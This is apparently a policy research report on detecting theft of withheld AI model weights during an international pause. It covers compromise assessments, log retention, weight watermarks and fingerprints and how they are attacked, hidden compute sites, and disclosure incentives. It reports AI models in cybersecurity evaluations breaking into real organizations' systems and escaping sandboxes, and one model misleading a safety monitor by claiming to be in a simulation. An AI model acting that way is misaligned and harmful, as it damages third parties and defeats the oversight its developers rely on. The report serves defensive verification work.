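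Such accounts would also have to cover the model's whole life, but companies commonly delete their logs after 90 days. A developer that started its accounts on the first day of the pause would have no figures for the preceding months, when it was training the model on thousands of connected machines and many more people could access the weights.

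## What can a compromise assessment establish?

A compromise assessment is a search for evidence that somebody has broken into a system at any time, including years ago. Continuous monitoring has to catch a theft while it is happening or soon afterwards. An assessment can find thefts that the monitors missed, and some from before the pause began, but only if they left traces that still exist. CrowdStrike, a security firm that sells these assessments, describes them as periodic, often monthly or quarterly.

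### How assessors work

The assessor and the developer first agree on the scope. For a withheld model, they need a list of every machine that has ever held the weights, every backup, the network equipment between those machines and the outside world, and everyone who has had access. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Google and Mandiant to finding one group of spies, makes the equipment list step zero. It recommends starting with equipment every organization has, such as firewalls and badge systems, then asking each team what else it runs, and finally scanning the network for active addresses that appear on no list. The scan may find machines that should have been retired.

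Next the assessor collects logs, disk images and memory images. A disk image is a complete copy of a disk, often with recoverable pieces of deleted files. A memory image records what a machine was doing at one moment, and restarting the machine before the image is taken destroys that information. *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2020), by the cyber agencies of five countries, therefore tells investigators to collect evidence before they fix anything. It also warns against alerting the intruder, who may start hiding their tracks, and against discussing the case on the suspect network.

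The assessor then searches this material for known traces, such as the digital fingerprints of malicious files or the addresses of servers that intruders have used before. A computer can do this quickly, and the matches are fairly easy to interpret, but the search finds only tools and servers that someone has already identified elsewhere.

Searching for unusual behaviour takes more judgement. The five agencies suggest working out what normal traffic looks like and then examining exceptions, such as a login at an odd hour, a machine that contacts the same address at regular intervals, or a burst of compressed files with names like 1.zip, which thieves create when packing data to send out. For a model, the obvious exception to look for is a bulk read of the weights that matches no scheduled job.

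Accounts and network devices need a separate review. The assessor checks that each account belongs to a real person or program with a reason to have it, and looks for accounts that existed only briefly. Yoder and colleagues describe a case in which intruders created an account on a server, used it to install their software, and deleted it, all within 13 minutes.

Finally, the assessor writes a report on what they searched and what they found. A good report also covers what they could not search. SISA's *Compromise assessment*, a security vendor's description of its service, requires logs that cover at least one month. A month of logs may be enough to find an intruder who is still active, but it would be nearly useless for finding someone who copied a model three years ago and left.

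### Month thirteen

The intrusions that lasted 393 days on average used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor program that lets intruders return whenever they like. Mandiant attributes it to groups with suspected links to China. The groups install it on network appliances, such as firewalls, and on the servers that manage virtual machines. Many companies leave these devices out of their inventories, and most standard security software won't run on them. Kutscher adds that the appliances have very little storage, so investigators often find little to examine.

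Searching for known traces hardly helps with this group, because Yoder and colleagues never saw it use the same malware sample or control address against two victims. One copy of the backdoor had a timer that kept it silent until a date months ahead. The intruders had installed that copy after the victim began investigating, so an assessor who only watched the network for a few weeks would have seen no traffic from it.

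Suppose an intruder enters a laboratory on 1 January and an assessor arrives 393 days later. If the laboratory keeps its logs for 90 days, they no longer cover the first ten months of the intrusion. The table shows where else the assessor could look.

| Source | What may still be there in month 13 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logs, kept for 90 days | Activity since the end of month ten | The entry, and any copying before then |
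| Windows User Access Logs | Attempts to connect to a server, often going back much further than other Windows logs | What the intruder read or copied |
| Windows records of browsed folders | Folders that somebody opened, including some on other machines | Whether any file left the building |
| Old backups | The intruder's software, even if the intruder has since removed it | Anything that came and went between two backups |
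| Management logs for virtual machines | The copying of a whole server | Events from before the oldest surviving log |
| Network appliances | Possibly the backdoor itself | Most of its history |

Backups were especially useful. In several cases the intruders had already removed BRICKSTORM, but investigators established from backup images that it had been there. Some companies first discovered the intrusion by scanning their backups.

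The management logs matter because they can record a technique that would also work for stealing weights. In at least two cases, the intruders cloned a virtual machine that held valuable secrets and read the files from the clone without switching it on, so the clone's security software never ran. In one logged example, they deleted the clone less than half an hour after starting to make it. If someone stole weights from a laboratory's virtual machine this way, the management log might hold the only direct record of the theft.

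A patient intruder can also wait for the logs to expire. F5, an American company whose networking products run inside most large corporations, discovered BRICKSTORM intruders in August 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2025), they had entered in late 2023 and then stayed almost completely inactive for more than a year. A person briefed on the case said that intruders typically do this to outlast the logs of companies that discard them after about a year. The five agencies recommend keeping logs for at least a year, so a company could follow that advice and still lose the record of how such an intruder got in.

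The Stack reported that John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, expected many organizations that looked for BRICKSTORM to find that the intruders had been in their systems undetected for some time.

### Finding nothing

An assessor could truthfully report "no evidence of compromise" without reading any logs. Evidence that no compromise occurred is much harder to get. Finding no traces of a theft counts as such evidence only if a theft would probably have left traces, they would have survived, and the assessor would have recognized them.

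The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Coast Guard searched for intruders at an American critical infrastructure organization and reported in July 2025 that they had found none. But the team couldn't carry out its whole search plan, because the organization did not send workstation logs to its central system, did not record the full commands that people ran, and kept too little history for a thorough look at the past. For example, the team could not properly look for intruders logging in with valid accounts or using software already on the machines, and sophisticated intruders use both methods.

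A clean result is decent evidence that no careless criminal using easily detected tools has broken in. It is very weak evidence that no capable state has, because the search would probably have found nothing even if one had.

### An exercise with a known answer

Somebody has to stage an intrusion to measure how often defenders find one. In 2023 a CISA team broke into a large US federal agency without warning its security staff and imitated a foreign state's hackers. The team took over the agency's main Windows network, reached its most sensitive servers, and crossed into another organization's systems. After five months, the security staff still did not appear to be investigating, and CISA told them about the intrusion. CISA and the staff then spent three months working out what the defenders had missed. CISA published the results in 2024.

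The intrusion had left plenty of evidence. Security software had quarantined several of the intruders' tools, including the file that first got them into the Windows network, but staff did not always review the alerts. System administrators investigated strange behaviour for weeks without telling the security team. One afternoon, a fault in one of the intruders' programs sent out eight gigabytes of continuous traffic, and the agency's tools did not classify it as abnormal. At that rate, a thief could take the two-terabyte model in 250 afternoons, or in three if it were compressed to a hundredth of its size.

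The agency's own forensic work is more worrying for anyone relying on assessments. Its analysts trusted the dates on files, which the intruders had altered, and so misjudged when the break-in had happened. After finding one malicious program, they wrote search rules that uncovered several similar ones but none from the intruders' six other toolkits. Their report on the initial break-in did not adequately cover how far the intruders had spread, so readers would have thought the damage was much smaller than it was.

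This is one exercise, so it can't establish a detection rate. The agency kept its logs for only 60 to 90 days and had weak internal barriers, and a developer guarding a withheld model should do much better. But CISA's team deliberately left the system logs intact so that the defenders could study them afterwards, which a real thief has no reason to do.

### When another victim finds the intruder

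In December 2020 the security firm FireEye investigated a break-in to its own network and traced it to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. Russian intelligence officers had hidden a backdoor in Orion updates distributed since March, and about 18,000 customers had installed them. FireEye published signs of the intrusion, so organizations that had suspected nothing could search their own records for them. They could easily check whether they had installed a bad update, but finding out whether the intruders had used the backdoor was harder and required logs from that spring.

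AI companies had a similar experience in July 2026, though the intruders were their own models. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that two days later the company began searching its stored records of 141,006 test runs in which its models might have reached the internet. Within a day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

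The search was fast but incomplete. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic came across test runs that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude, Anthropic's model, reviewed those. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

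The first search found three of the four incidents now known and missed the fourth because of its scope. The wider search found all four again, which was a useful check on it, although Anthropic presumably designed that search with those incidents in mind. If the company had kept its records for only 90 days, the records of the January incident would have been gone before anyone started looking.

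The episode also suggests that old logs are becoming more valuable, because AI can read far more of them than human analysts could. However, a new AI monitor that Anthropic tested missed the most serious of these incidents because it accepted the misbehaving model's written claim to be in a simulation. A thief who can write to a laboratory's logs might try to mislead a monitor in a similar way.

An intrusion discovered at one company helps others search their own systems only if the same intruder left similar traces at each. The SolarWinds intruders did, because they sent the same backdoor to thousands of companies. The BRICKSTORM group avoids reusing files or addresses, so one of its victims can tell the others little about what to search for.

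### What a clean report does to the 14%

In the earlier example, 910 developers have had no alarm after five years, but 131 of them have had their model stolen, and monitoring would eventually reveal only 20 of those thefts. The table assumes that all 910 order an assessment and that assessors never report a theft that didn't happen. It gives the chance of a hidden theft for a developer whose reports are all clean.

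| Assessment | Hidden thefts it leaves, out of 131 | Chance of a hidden theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 14% |
| One that finds 60% of all hidden thefts | 52 | 6% |
| Two independent ones, each finding 60% | 21 | 3% |
| Two with the same blind spots, each finding 60% | 52 | 6% |
| One that finds everything monitoring would eventually reveal, and nothing else | 111 | 12% |

If *p* is the chance of a hidden theft before the assessment and *s* is the share of hidden thefts it would find, the chance after a clean report is

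*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

As the last row of the table shows, an assessor who reads the same logs as the monitors and applies the same rules may make no mistakes and still lower the chance by only two percentage points. To do better, the assessor has to examine things the monitors don't, such as old backups, forgotten copies and the building's door records. Hiring a different firm for a second assessment doesn't by itself make it independent, because if nobody recorded the traffic through a particular firewall, every firm will miss what went through it.

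An assessment is also limited by how far back the logs go. Of the 131 hidden thefts, about 9 took place in the last 90 days of the five years, about 33 in the last year, and about 82 in the last three. If an assessor could find every theft in the period the surviving logs cover but none from before it, the chance of a hidden theft after a clean report would be 13.5% with 90 days of logs, 11% with one year, and 6% with three.

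The result also depends on the assumed theft rate. If it is 20% a year instead of 5%, the chance of a hidden theft after five years without a detected one is about 50%, and a clean report from an assessor who would find 60% of such thefts lowers that chance only to 28%.

All this depends on *s*, which nobody knows in advance. A developer can estimate it by staging thefts, as CISA did, and counting how many the assessor finds, but a few trials give only a rough estimate. If the assessor finds three out of five, the best estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%, so the chance of a hidden theft after a clean report could be from 1% to 12%. Getting that chance below 1% would take an assessor who finds about 94% of hidden thefts. To show that level of skill with 95% confidence, the assessor would have to find all of 49 staged thefts.

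Many real assessments will find signs of an intrusion but won't settle whether the weights were stolen. For example, the assessor may find the remains of a backdoor on a machine that could reach the weights, but no logs from the time. Suppose assessors find something like this at half of the developers with a hidden theft, and at 5% of those without one, because an intruder got in but never took the model. Such a finding would raise the chance of a theft from 14% to 63%. The developer would have to take it very seriously, though in more than a third of such cases nobody would have stolen the weights.

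### What to keep from the first day

An assessor in the fifth year can examine only what the developer kept in the first. At a minimum, this means:

- complete logs from every machine, network device and door that could give access to the weights, including the systems that manage virtual machines
- disk and memory images of those machines from the start of the pause and at regular intervals afterwards
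- a register of every copy of the weights, including backups, test copies and copies that staff have destroyed
- a list of everyone who has had access, with dates and reasons, including contractors and people who have left
- every alarm, including those that staff dismissed, with the files that set it off

The agency in CISA's exercise kept quarantined files for only 30 days, so the ones its investigators later wanted were already gone.

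Saving storage space is a weak reason to delete logs here. A laboratory that produced 100 gigabytes of logs a day would have about 183 terabytes after five years, which would fit on ten large hard disks.

The logs also have to be tamper-evident. One common method is to give each entry a short digital fingerprint, calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it. Changing an old entry then changes every later fingerprint. If the developer gives the latest fingerprint to the other parties every day, an assessor can tell whether an intruder or the developer has since changed earlier entries. The fingerprints don't disclose what is in the logs, so even rivals can hold them. But the method protects only what the machines recorded. If an intruder stops a machine from logging, the fingerprints will still be valid even though the record is incomplete.

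A memory image of a machine running the model contains some or all of the weights, so an intruder could steal them from a poorly secured evidence archive. The developer could leave the weights out of the images and keep only fingerprints of them, or store the images under the same protection as the model. Logs are also sensitive, because an intruder can use them to learn what the monitors look for.

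None of this recovers what the developer deleted before the pause. But a developer that keeps logs for 90 days still has the previous three months of them on the first day of the pause, and it can preserve them by switching off automatic deletion. It loses another day of logs for each day it delays. It makes sense to do the most thorough assessment at the start, when the most evidence of earlier thefts remains.

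Developers still need their old logs even if they run regular assessments. An assessor in the second year may search that year's records properly and still miss an attacker's tool that nobody recognizes until the fourth year. If the developer still has the records, it can search them again, as the SolarWinds victims did.

### What an assessor could sign each year

F5 obtained several outside opinions after intruders stole some of its source code. Customers feared that the intruders had also planted something in it. According to CyberScoop's *F5 discloses breach tied to nation-state threat actor*, the security firms NCC Group and IOActive attested that they had found no critical vulnerabilities in the code, and NCC Group added that it had found no backdoors so far. Other investigators found no evidence that the intruders had altered the code.

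These are useful statements about F5's own files, which the firms could inspect. An assessor can check for changes to a file by comparing it with a trusted earlier version, but this comparison would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights.

Companies also tend to limit such statements in time. A week after announcing the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) wrote that, "based on our review to date", it had not identified other activity of that severity or scale. That qualification is appropriate while an investigation is running, but other parties to a pause would need to know how much of the evidence the review had covered.

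A credible yearly certificate would therefore contain mostly facts about the search. The assessor could state that the logs were unaltered and covered, say, 361 of the year's 365 days, and that the register of copies matched the disks they found. They could list the machines and people they examined, and those they couldn't. They could also report that they found 17 of 20 thefts that the developer's staff had staged without telling the assessor how, and no trace of a real one. The other parties could make their own estimate from this. A result of 17 out of 20 means that the assessor would probably find between 62% and 97% of such thefts.

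An assessor could not honestly certify that nobody has stolen the model, or that no copy exists elsewhere. They could say nothing useful about periods without logs, and little about an employee who had permission to handle the weights and never did anything unusual on a computer. They also could not rule out theft by methods that nobody has thought to simulate in a test.

A clean result also goes out of date. In the example, an assessment that can detect 60% of hidden thefts and finds none lowers the chance of a hidden theft to 6%. If the developer then goes another year without an alarm or a new assessment, the chance rises back above 9%.

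## What signs outside the laboratory would reveal a theft?

An assessor can't rule out that a copy of the model exists elsewhere. But a thief gains little from a stolen model without using it, and that use can be visible. The thief may publish the weights, sell access, write text with the model, or fill a building with chips that need power and staff. An intelligence service may also overhear the thieves talking about it.

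### Tests on the weights

If a suspicious model turns up, an owner who believes it was stolen has to show that it descends from their own. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes watermarks, which an owner deliberately adds, from fingerprints, which the owner measures in a model as it is. An owner who learns of a theft can still take a fingerprint, but a watermark helps only if it was added before the thief copied the model.

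In their January 2026 study of compression, Brown and colleagues also tested a watermark for stolen weights, a 128-bit message giving the time and origin of a particular copy. If every server's copy carried a different message, a recovered copy would show where the theft happened and roughly when.

The researchers hid the message in one layer of a model by nudging randomly chosen weights up or down by 6σ/√*R*, where σ is the typical spread of the layer's weights and *R* is the number of weights they nudged. With 10,000 weights, each nudge is only 6% of σ. Because the owner knows which weights to check and in which direction, the owner can add the nudges together. They total 600σ, while the weights' ordinary variation comes to about 100σ, so the signal is six times as strong as the noise.

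Marking the layer took a tenth of a second on one chip. After the researchers trained the model on another 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. This is encouraging, but the test was light. In the same study, they used a billion tokens, over 800 times as many, to repair a compressed model. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove the mark.

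In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) developed a fingerprint that needs no preparation. They multiply pairs of weight matrices within each block of a model, subtract the pattern that training produces in every model of this type, and compare the remainder with that of another model. The resulting score is near 1 if the two models share an ancestor and near 0 if they don't.

Two models fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 2 scored above 0.99. Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 much further, scored 0.336. Seven unrelated models of the same shape scored no more than 0.0004. Shuffling and rescaling the neurons to disguise the weights did not change the score. In a small test model, an attacker could reliably push the score below the detection threshold, but doing so reduced the model's performance by 12%.

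The test doesn't show which model came first, and it works only on two models with the same depth and width. It also needs unrelated models of the same depth and width for comparison, which may not exist for a secret frontier model. With seven comparison models, the formal guarantee is only that the chance of a false match is at most one in eight, although the observed gap in scores was very large.

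Both tests require the suspect model's weights. The owner would have them if the thief published the model or inspectors seized it, but a company selling a stolen model's answers over the internet won't hand over the weights.

### Tests on the answers

Some owners train a model to give a secret reply to a secret question, then ask any suspicious service that question. Researchers often call this a fingerprint too, although the owner adds it. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning completely erased one such fingerprint. It also reports that its own method, which teaches the model a body of knowledge instead of a fixed reply, lasted better.

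A hostile host can also attack a fingerprint without fine-tuning the model. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten fingerprinting schemes in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* and defeated eight every time, with little loss of quality for ordinary users. One attack blocked the model's most likely opening words, because a memorized reply is nearly always the most likely one. Another filtered out questions that looked like gibberish. A newer scheme in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) uses natural-sounding questions, which should be harder to filter.

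The owner may be unable to query the model and only able to read published text. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) presents a watermark designed for this case. Many large models contain "experts", sub-networks of which only a few are active for each token. The owner trains three secretly chosen experts to favour a secret list of tokens. To check a text, the owner runs it through the original model, finds where those experts would have been active, and counts how often a token from the list follows.

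Across eight models, this method caught an average of 92.5% of watermarked texts at a 1% false-alarm rate. In tests on two of the models, it still caught 60% and 66% after a thief's fine-tuning, but only 35% and 57% after another model paraphrased the text. An owner with many texts from one source can do better by combining the results. If 35 of 100 texts test positive when about one would by chance, the source is suspicious even though most test negative.

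Models retain their most recent training data best, which gives the owner another test. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a suspect model predicts the owner's later training examples better than the earlier ones. The owner shuffled the examples at random, so an unrelated model's predictions should not track their order. In experiments on more than 40 fine-tuned models, the probability of so strong a match by chance was around one in 100 million or less in all but six cases. The test requires the original training order, so that record is also worth keeping.

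| Test | What the owner needs | After further training | Can distillation cause a match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Suspect's weights, and a mark added before the theft | Whole message recovered after 1.2 million tokens | No, since distillation copies no weights |
| Thakur and Khoury | Both sets of weights | Score of 0.336 or more for Llama 2's descendants | No: distilled models scored about 0.002 |
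| te Lintelo and colleagues | Text, and a mark added before the theft | 60–66% of texts caught | Yes: 79–81% of texts caught |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Answers or text, and the training order | Clear match in all but six cases | Possibly, since the test detects any dependence on the owner's training run |

All these tests fail against a thief who uses the model only in secret, because the owner has neither weights nor text to examine. A covert project that uses a stolen model for AI research does not have to show anyone its output. An intelligence service that uses one to write phishing messages exposes a little text, but te Lintelo and colleagues' test detects only about half of watermarked texts that are 100 tokens long, even if nobody has altered them.

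### When a rival suddenly catches up

If a rival company that was a year behind catches up within a few months, theft would explain it. But so would good research or distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

Distillation is common enough to be a serious alternative. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*). The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, partly through resellers that hid their identities.

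The agencies may have some details wrong. They list GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both models first appeared. Perhaps they meant later versions of R1 and V3. The general accusation doesn't depend on this detail, but the discrepancy illustrates how hard it is for outsiders to work out what went into a rival's model.

Distillation also makes models resemble each other, so a rival's chatbot that sounds like the owner's is weak evidence of theft. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that even models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant.

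The table uses an invented example. Before any sign appears, the owner thinks there is a 5% chance that the rival has stolen its withheld model, a 45% chance that the rival is only distilling the owner's public models, and a 50% chance that it is doing neither. The chance of a sudden advance is 60% after a theft, 40% with distillation and 15% with neither. The chance that the models then sound alike is 80% after a theft or with distillation, and 20% with neither. A watermark placed only in the withheld model shows up 60% of the time after a theft and 1% of the time otherwise.

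| What the owner has seen | Theft | Distillation | Independent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| The rival catches up | 11% | 63% | 26% |
| Its model also sounds like the owner's | 13% | 79% | 8% |
| Its text also carries the withheld model's watermark | 90% | 9% | 1% |

The sudden advance doubles the probability that a theft occurred but leaves it low. The resemblance mostly rules out independent progress but barely helps to distinguish theft from distillation. Only the watermark is convincing evidence of theft, because outsiders should not have been able to distil a model they could not query. The owner therefore must not use the withheld model to write training data for a public one, because the watermark could pass into the public model and from there into a rival's.

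Theft becomes more likely if the rival overtakes every model on sale. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models typically perform significantly worse than the model they learned from. If an advance that large has a 5% chance under either innocent explanation and a 60% chance after a theft, the chance of theft rises from 5% to about 39%. A developer could reasonably start an urgent investigation at that point, but there would still probably have been no theft.

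A state running a covert project would probably hide its progress. If a theft led to a visible advance only 10% of the time, seeing the rival catch up would lower the estimated chance of theft from 5% to 2%, because innocent companies reveal new models more often than thieves do. A lack of visible progress would be weak evidence either way.

### Looking for the chips

A secret project still needs chips, and there are records of who bought them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the remaining 4.5 million is probably traceable too, but the paper estimates that roughly a million chips would still be unaccounted for, which would be enough for ten secret projects with 100,000 chips each.

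Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located facilities holding just 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large ones.

Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts. Inspectors can look for that much demand on the grid, though a state might generate the power itself, since some warships carry reactors of a similar size. Chip efficiency also improves about 1.6 times each year, so after five years the same amount of computing would need only about 12 megawatts.

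Satellite images can show cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above ten megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. The table combines their description of sites of different sizes with the earlier assumptions about the two-terabyte model, which needs 32 H100s per running copy.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite would see | Copies it could run | Time for a training run of 10^26 operations |
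|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd on such a small building | 312 | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 31 | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 3 | 79 years |

These descriptions assume nobody is trying to hide. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice. They also warn that their ten-megawatt limit is based on a single open-source analysis, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

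### Running a stolen model is harder to see than training a new one

A site with 1,000 chips could run 31 copies of the stolen model while looking like a hotel from above, but training a successor there would take eight years. A thief can therefore use the model at a site well below the size that satellites can reliably detect, but can't train a better one within a year at a single site that small.

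The thief could spread the training over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines this loophole in the draft treaty's 16-chip limit, which counted only computing power. A cheat could link thousands of smaller clusters over the internet and, if inspectors found one, deny that it was part of a larger network. MIRI's researcher simulated such networks and proposed that clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory should also have to register. This rule would nearly double the cost of secret training at the frontier and require five times as many sites. MIRI expects such a network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, so someone involved would probably reveal it.

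The memory rule would also stop a thief from running the full two-terabyte model on sixteen unregistered H200s, though a copy stored at half the precision would still fit under the limit.

Spreading chips across many sites is much easier for someone who only runs the model. Chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly, but separate copies don't need to communicate, so they can run in different cities. A small team could look after a hundred containers of 100 chips each, which together could run 300 copies. A project running 15,000 copies would be harder to hide, because it would need about half a million H100-equivalents however it arranged them.

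Running a stolen model also looks less suspicious than training a new one at sites that inspectors already know. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used basic chip readings to tell training from other work with 98.2% accuracy in tests that included 20 families of evasion tactics. That method would help enforce a ban on training, but inspectors would have to compare a running model's weights with those of the withheld model to recognize it as stolen.

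If inspectors find a hidden site, they have proved a breach of the agreement but not a theft. To prove a theft, they must also recover the model from the site's chips before the operators wipe it.

### What people might reveal

Two of the methods above depend on somebody talking. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work alongside technical checks. States can start these with little new technology. How well they work is unclear, because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Two historical cases are useful here, one of a theft and one of a broken treaty.

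Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, began passing British atomic research to the Soviet Union in 1941. He went to Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, in 1944, and in June 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He returned to Britain in 1946 and became a senior scientist at its atomic research centre.

American codebreakers had meanwhile been working since 1943 on intercepted Soviet telegrams, in a project later known as Venona. The Soviet cipher would have been unbreakable if the Soviets had used each page of its key only once, but they had printed duplicates of some pages. In late 1946 the codebreakers read a wartime message that listed scientists working on the bomb. In the late summer of 1949 a message from 1944 led them to Fuchs. He confessed in January 1950 and went to prison that March.

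By then the Soviet Union had already used the stolen design. Its first bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a close copy of the American one. The CIA had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. American aircraft detected the fallout within days, so Washington soon knew that the Soviet Union had a bomb, but the fallout could not show how it had built one. Theft was only one possible explanation, since Soviet physicists were very able and the US government had published a long account of the bomb project in 1945. Investigators identified the thief only through the decrypted telegrams, more than four years after he had handed over the design and eight years after he had started spying.

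The codebreakers could easily have missed the theft. They eventually read about half of the relevant 1944 telegrams, but fewer than 2% of those from 1945. By the time Fuchs was arrested, Soviet agents had told Moscow about the codebreaking project, but Moscow could do nothing about messages the Americans had already collected. Old intercepts, like old logs, can become readable years later. But the British would not reveal the decrypts in court, so they needed Fuchs's confession to convict him. A government that learns of stolen weights from a similar source may be sure of the theft but unwilling to show the other parties its proof.

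In the second case, a state hid a biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union was one of the sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of such weapons and came into force in March 1975. The convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union had already set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical business and secretly developed weapons. Biopreparat and the military laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

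In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in 1980. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. People do catch anthrax that way, and some respected Western scientists took the explanation seriously for years. In 1994, 15 years after the leak, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

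Insiders revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989, more than fourteen years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. He described a programme far larger than Western governments had believed. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of Pasechnik's account. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

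This gives little reason to expect a large secret to leak quickly. If 30,000 people worked on the programme for those fourteen and a half years, it produced one defector like Pasechnik in about 435,000 person-years. At that rate, a covert AI project with 500 staff would have about a 0.1% chance each year of producing a similar defector. But most of the 30,000 knew only their own small part. If only 1,000 people knew enough to expose the programme, the same calculation gives the AI project a 3.4% chance each year, or about 29% over ten years.

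One case isn't enough to estimate the rate, and the Soviet Union made it unusually hard to leave. A modern project might recruit scientists who have worked abroad and have friends there, and a treaty that offered them money and asylum would give them more reason to talk. But a group that only runs a stolen model may need a few dozen people instead of 500, and most of them wouldn't need to know where the model came from.

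## What can the parties do about a failure they cannot see?

The people running a stolen model may never talk, so the parties to a pause will mostly depend on the company it was stolen from to report the theft. The company has several reasons to keep quiet. A report would embarrass it, and other thieves would learn that its defences can be beaten. The report might also end the pause, which the company may want to continue. And if an intelligence service discovers the theft, the government may forbid the company to mention it, as the British kept the decrypted telegrams out of Fuchs's trial.

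### Fifteen months of silence at OpenAI

In 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest technologies. Executives told the staff and the board at a company-wide meeting that April. *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (Fox Business) reports that they did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell federal law enforcement, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known connection to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach when the New York Times revealed it in July 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

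The hacker never reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, so this breach was far less serious than a theft of weights, and the executives' reasons were defensible. In a pause, though, the other parties would badly want to know whether a foreign state was involved, and they can't check a company's judgement on that if they never hear about the breach. This one took 15 months to reach the press, even though OpenAI had told its whole staff.

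Current law would not necessarily force a victim to disclose a theft. California's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives the largest developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. But KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that this covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. A quiet theft of weights would presumably not qualify until somebody used them to hurt people. KQED also warned in July that silence from Google DeepMind and Meta did not mean their models had never escaped. CNN then reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported a similar admission by Google in September.

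A pause agreement could impose a stricter duty, but the penalties would need some thought. Suppose disclosure costs a company *D*. If the company stays silent, the theft comes out anyway with probability *q*, and the company then pays *D* plus a penalty *P* for having hidden it. A company that cares only about these costs will disclose if

*P* > *D* × (1 − *q*) / *q*.

If one hidden theft in five comes out, the penalty for hiding it has to be more than four times the developer's loss from disclosure, *D*, and if only one in twenty does, more than nineteen times. It may be easier to lower *D*, for example by promising that nobody will punish a developer for a theft it reports promptly.

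Whistleblowers could raise *q*. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues would offer them asylum and void any contract that silences them. Their examples of what people might report are hidden chips, banned training and false declarations. A developer that conceals a theft has broken none of those rules, so the agreement should make concealment a violation to ensure that employees who expose it are protected.

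### Why a report of theft may meet with doubt

A government that wants to leave a pause without taking the blame could invent a theft or present a suspicious login as one. It could also name a rival as the thief to get the rival sanctioned or its data centres inspected. If developers exchange daily fingerprints of their logs, nobody can forge old entries, but a government that planned ahead could still stage a break-in at its own laboratory.

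The other parties may reasonably give more weight to a report of theft from a member that benefits from the pause than from one that has complained about it for a year. A claim that no theft has occurred is harder to judge, because an honest developer that has missed a theft will make the same claim as one whose model is safe. Even a yearly certificate of no theft is mostly evidence of how well someone searched.

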